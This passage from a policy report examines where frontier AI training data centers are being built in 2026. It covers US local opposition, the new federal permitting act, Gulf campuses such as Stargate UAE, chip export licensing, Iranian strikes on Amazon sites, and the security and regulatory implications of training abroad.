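Texas is one of those states, according to Liu and colleagues. A developer that meets a ban in one county can usually try the next county or another state, so scattered local bans are more likely to move training within the country than out of it. Statewide restrictions would be harder to avoid, especially in Texas, which has been one of the easiest places to build. The Carnegie model's 24-month figure assumes that a Texas-like place is available and leaves out the zoning stage, where most of these fights happen. If opposition added a year to the typical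 American project, the United States would fall from second to fifth in the ranking.

On-site gas also makes data centers harder to defend politically. If developers finished every gas plant now planned at data center sites, emissions from American power generation would rise by about 10% from their 2025 level, according to a BloombergNEF report that Liu and colleagues cite. In the summer of 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency exempted gas plants that have no grid connection from some acid-rain rules, which may speed up individual projects but also gives opponents another grievance. In Louisiana, the Sierra Club has joined a legal challenge to the gas plants that would power a Meta data center, and one of its attorneys said the case relies heavily on state law.

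Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues thought it unlikely to take effect but described the opposition behind it as a "genuine political groundswell".

### What Washington has done

In a January 2025 executive order, President Joe Biden told the Defense and Energy Departments to offer federal land for large AI data centers. In July, President Donald Trump replaced that order with his own, telling agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centers and the power equipment that serves them, and to offer federal land. Neither order could override a zoning board's decision about private land.

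Courts and regulators have also changed the rules, with mixed results. *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026) reports that a court ruling narrowing the Clean Water Act has let dozens of data centers skip a slow federal permit. Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* that David LaCerte of FERC, the federal energy regulator, warned that the agency would impose its own solutions if grid operators failed to fix their rules for large electricity users.

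But in October FERC rejected most of a plan under which the grid operator PJM would cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation. FERC found that this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). By the end of November, Allsup's *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (2026) described the rules facing developers as more fractured than ever.

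Congress then passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The House approved it 249 to 176 on December 1, 2026, after the Senate had passed it. Trump signed it two days later (Portuondo 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*). The act covers data centers, pipelines, public transit and many other projects. Its main changes for AI developers concern reviews, lawsuits, power lines and costs.

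Under the act, agencies face tighter deadlines, and projects with limited federal involvement no longer need NEPA review. Opponents generally have 150 days to challenge an approval in court, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The act also makes it harder for the federal government to take back a final permit. These changes address IFP's complaint that the threat of lawsuits leaves investors uncertain for years. However, the 150-day limit applies only to filing, so a case filed in time may still take a long time to resolve.

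The act requires regional grid operators to coordinate their planning, and it reduces states' power to delay interstate power lines and to challenge projects over water quality. These changes are probably the most useful part of the act for large training sites, because new lines take years and often need federal approval. They will help later sites more than those due in 2028, which must already have most of their approvals.

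Under BAAJA, data centers must pay for their own grid connections, as ABC News explained in *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). Utilities must also charge them more for transmission and use the money to lower other customers' charges. Before the bill passed, Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues estimated in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (2026) that data centers could pay $55 billion for transmission, $35 billion more than under the old policy. Spread over 10 GW of data centers, the extra $35 billion would be $350 million per 100 MW, equal to the UAE's advantage in the Carnegie model. It would be only $70 million per 100 MW if spread over 50 GW, less than the cost of a three-month delay.

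The administration expects the act to bring $1.5 trillion of energy investment. Opponents, including the environmental law group Earthjustice, warned that it would fast-track polluting data centers, while some supporters said it would not help data centers at all. Heatmap News argued that the act would help data centers in some ways but would not be purely beneficial to the industry.

Most data centers are on private land, so developers still need state and local approval, and the act leaves zoning to states and towns. It offers local authorities technical help in assessing proposals, but they can still reject them. It also doesn't increase the supply of transformers or gas turbines. Liu and colleagues found that opponents were confident they could keep blocking projects, and the new act may intensify the backlash.

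Developers have started to offer more in return for consent. Amazon has stopped asking for non-disclosure agreements about planned projects, and the economist Jacob Hochard expects companies to pay for visible benefits such as roads, schools and hospital improvements. They can afford to, since avoiding a three-month delay at a single 100 MW site is worth $178 million by the Carnegie figures. But a new school may not win over residents who worry mainly about noise and water.

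## How much AI training has moved to the Gulf, and what holds it back?

By early December 2026 there was no public evidence that anyone had trained a frontier model in the Gulf. Governments and companies have announced several gigawatts of AI data centers there, but little of that capacity is running. In October, the trade journal article *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (MEED, 2026) described the region's data-center pipeline as almost entirely at the design stage.

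### What the Gulf offers

The Gulf states offer AI companies energy, state money and quick decisions. Officials in the UAE can direct state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, whereas an American developer may have to deal with several utilities, a grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the Gulf's regulatory processes "swift or nonexistent". Tim Fist, who co-wrote IFP's forecast, told the newsletter Transformer in 2024 that the UAE and Saudi Arabia had built power plants quickly and would probably be good at building the next ten. Both governments also want new industries that reduce their dependence on oil, and they can fund them.

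The Gulf states don't have much spare electricity, though. The six of them generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. (A terawatt-hour is what 1 GW delivers in 1,000 hours.) A 5 GW campus running at full load all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, which is 1% of American generation but more than 5% of the Gulf's. It would equal about a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. So the UAE's advantage is how fast the state can add power, and it would have to add a lot for a single campus.

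### What is planned and what is running

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the U.S. and the UAE announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 GW. The Emirati company G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The agreement reserves the computing for big American cloud companies and other approved providers. Under the deal, the UAE was also expected to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). At that rate, filling the campus would take about five years.

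The Saudi agreement of the same month consisted of company deals worth over $80 billion in cross-border AI investment. The main Saudi partner is Humain, a government-backed AI company. By November 2025, Humain planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips and develop data centers with Elon Musk's xAI, including a 500 MW facility, according to a wire story carried by KFGO.

| Project | Owner and partners | Planned | Running | Chips | Likely use |
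|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank | 1 GW, with the first 200 MW due in 2026 | No confirmed start by mid-November 2026 | G42 licensed for up to 35,000 GB300s in 2025; no license needed since July 2026 | Mostly inference, judging by the stated customers |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | G42 and American cloud companies | 4 GW | None; officials are revising the design | Part of the UAE's 500,000 a year | Regional cloud services, so mostly inference |
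| Humain and xAI, Saudi Arabia | Humain and xAI | 500 MW | None reported | Humain licensed for up to 35,000 GB300s in 2025 | Not stated |
| Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain | Amazon | Already built | In use until Iran struck three of them in March 2026 | No figure; no license needed in the UAE since July 2026 | Cloud services for the region |

Stargate UAE is the furthest along of the new projects. On November 17, 2026, its first 200 MW were still "supposed to be live this year", according to the IT Business Net newswire item *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026). If they open on schedule, they will have taken about 19 months from groundbreaking. That is fast, but Amazon and Anthropic's Indiana site brought nearly 500 MW online in 18 months. The Emirati site would start with at most a quarter of the computing power that Abilene had in November.

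The chip licenses of 2025 were also small. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips need roughly 70 MW, about a fifteenth of the power the Indiana site has for computing.

The same chips can train models or run them, so the expected uses in the table are inferred from the partners' announcements. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said Stargate UAE would be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, which describes running models. The announcements don't rule out training.

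Qatar may be next. It can import up to 300,000 AI chips through 2028, two-thirds of them for American-run data centers, according to *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a blog post by the technology company iFynx. The US government has not published the terms.

### What drew the projects there?

Diplomacy, Emirati money and nearby customers explain Stargate UAE better than a shortage of American power does. The Commerce Department presented the campus as a way to serve the nearly half of the world's population living within 2,000 miles of the UAE. Being near users speeds up replies during inference but does nothing for training. In return for access to chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, so some Emirati money is helping OpenAI build there. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes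 the chip approvals as part of a broader "Compute Diplomacy".

The UAE also has its own reasons to want the industry. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

Power may have mattered more to xAI in Saudi Arabia, but that is a guess based on its Tennessee site, where it installed its own gas turbines. Amazon's sites are the easiest to explain because they serve cloud customers in the region.

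Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, told the publication Transformer that a "power crunch" in the United States was behind the Gulf deals of 2024. Two years later, AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* argued that local opposition and grid limits were pushing Silicon Valley to explore building abroad. It added that new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could lengthen American delays, because imports met 71% of demand for large transformers in 2023.

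One episode from 2024 fits poorly with these informed judgments about motives. OpenAI's Sam Altman had reportedly discussed building in the UAE, and turned to American sites only after officials in Washington objected. If a shortage of power in the US had been the deciding constraint, he could not have switched so easily.

An overseas data center is weak evidence for the energy argument because American companies routinely build abroad for other reasons. Many customers want computing nearby, and some countries' privacy laws require it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used public reports up to the third quarter of 2024 to identify 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48% of them by investment value, even before the Gulf agreements.

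Better evidence would be a developer that looked for an American site, could not get power by the date it needed, and then put the same training run abroad. Internal comparisons showing how many months the foreign site would save would also help, as would a move to a country that offers quick power without also offering sovereign wealth fund money or a chip deal. Finland and Canada come close to that, so moves there would be a better test than moves to Abu Dhabi.

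### Export licenses for chips

American companies design and sell almost all AI chips, so the U.S. government can influence who builds large AI data centers anywhere in the world. Sellers need a license from the U.S. Commerce Department to export advanced chips to many countries, and the department can refuse the license, limit the number of chips or attach conditions. When it approved the sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025, it held both companies to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor them, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

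U.S. export licensing has slowed Gulf projects and influenced who runs them. In September 2024, Microsoft was still waiting for licenses to ship some parts for its project with G42. The first license under the 2025 agreement covered only data centers that American companies operate in the UAE and included no chips for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

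The US has greatly loosened its limits on AI chip exports to the UAE. On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department let approved companies there, including G42 and American companies such as Amazon and xAI, buy AI chips without licenses (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The department cited the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February, another sign that the chip supply depends on diplomacy.

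Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that G42 can now buy as many chips as it likes but must become an American company within nine months. Critics fear that its computing power could still be rented to China.

Washington keeps some leverage even without licenses. It can take a company off the approved list, and losing access to the next generation of chips would hurt that company. But recovering chips that are already installed would be much harder.

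### The war with Iran

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes also interrupted their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage, according to Brookings. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In a video released in April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

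The UAE is redesigning the 5 GW campus, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four sources told Reuters that it would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering air defenses and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. The first phase should continue with some added protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned, and an Nvidia executive said in October that the company's plans for the region "have not changed", according to Combs's *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (2026).

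Splitting the campus across several sites would make it harder to destroy but less useful for training, because its main attraction was a huge number of chips in one place. Distances within the UAE are short, so fast data links between the sites could make up for part of the loss.

Insurance has become a serious cost. After the fighting began, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold to $5 million for $100 million of coverage, by one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. They modeled two war scenarios for their 100 MW data center, which in peacetime is worth 3.5% more in the UAE than in the United States:

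- In a **short war**, the project opens six months late, the building and everything else except the computing equipment cost 10% more, and insurance costs 0.5% of the capital investment each year. The Emirati site ends up worth about 1.7% less than the American one.
- In a **prolonged war**, the delay is a year, the extra construction cost is 20% and insurance costs 1% a year. The Emirati site is worth about 7.8% less, and the UAE falls to sixth of the ten countries.

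Both scenarios assume much cheaper insurance than the quoted price. Insuring a whole site at 5% a year would cost five times what the prolonged scenario allows. However, the quote dates from soon after the war began, and some measures of financial risk in the region have since settled. It is hard to tell which scenario is closer to the truth. Stargate UAE's first phase is officially on time, but the rest of the campus has no final design, and Amazon's outage lasted at least six months.

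### Trump's threat of a tax

On November 20, 2026, Trump said that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built data centers in other countries. According to Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026), Trump argued that otherwise "China will take all of them" and admitted that he had not yet told his officials. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) noted that he gave no rate, starting date or legal authority for the tax.

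Trump's one example was a project in Finland. He didn't name the company, but *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google had announced a €13 billion investment there in September. None of the White House's releases that day set out a policy, and no detailed plan is known to have followed by early December.

Even a modest tax could outweigh the UAE's peacetime lead of about $350 million per site in the Carnegie model. But a tax on American builders might not apply to Stargate UAE, which G42 is building, unless G42 has become American by then. The tax would also penalize the kind of project that Trump unveiled in Abu Dhabi. And it would not add any power in the United States, so a developer that couldn't get electricity there would still have to wait.

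For now, the threat's main effect is uncertainty. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes it as a policy risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) reports that others think the uncertainty over American policy could give local companies an edge.

### The security case against training abroad

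Brookings groups the risks of overseas AI sites under theft, foreign law, dependence and physical attack. Spies or insiders could steal a model's weights (the internal values that training produces) or tamper with the system. The host government could use its laws to make a company hand over data or change how it operates. If much of American AI depended on a few foreign sites, the hosts could use that in a diplomatic dispute, and Washington might feel obliged to defend the sites. Brookings also notes that even reinforced buildings and air defenses may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones.

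The paper is the first of a series and doesn't yet estimate how likely any of this is. It considers which kinds of work could safely go to which countries, and treats training and research as the most sensitive. It doesn't conclude that foreign hosting is always unacceptable.

CNAS favors keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, while supplying other partners, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with less powerful computing under security conditions. Supporters of this approach worry that refusing to supply the Gulf states would push them toward Chinese suppliers.

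Keeping training at home while running models abroad has two weaknesses. First, a data center that only runs a model still holds a copy of its weights, so this approach does not prevent theft abroad unless companies also keep their best models off foreign sites. Second, the planned 5 GW campus would be about four times as large as any site running today, so only the conditions on its use would keep it from becoming a frontier training site.

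Phillips-Robins and colleagues favor working with the Gulf but relying more on democratic allies. They worry about the Gulf governments' ties to China and their interest in using AI for surveillance. They point out that computing in the Gulf would not fix delays for users in Asia and the Pacific. Spreading sites among allies would also make any single attack or political dispute less damaging.

This plan is difficult because most of the allies in their model build more slowly than the United States. Copyright law could also make frontier training hard in some countries. Finland is one of the few allies that could compete, but Trump singled it out for his tax.

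### Do American safety rules stop at the border?

An American developer would not escape American safety rules just by training in Abu Dhabi. International law lets a country regulate what its citizens and companies do abroad, as well as what happens on its territory. The US government could regulate OpenAI as the developer wherever its chips are. As Richardson and colleagues explain, it could also require the company that operates the data center to keep records or check how customers use the computing. If the operator is foreign, the government could still attach conditions to chip sales.

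American companies operate enough foreign projects for the second route to matter. They operated 56%, by value, of the foreign projects that reportedly involved AI. This estimate is rough because Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for about half of those projects.

A legal claim does not guarantee control, because the host government may have a competing claim. It could keep American inspectors out or order the company to do something that American law forbids. Pilz similarly argued in 2024 that the United States has less influence over whether people use computing responsibly when more of it is abroad.

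Whether a company could avoid a rule by training abroad would also depend on how the rule is worded. If Congress required reports only from large data centers on American soil, a company could avoid the requirement by moving its chips abroad. It would have to move its headquarters to avoid a rule on developers, or give up its American customers to avoid a rule on models sold in the United States.
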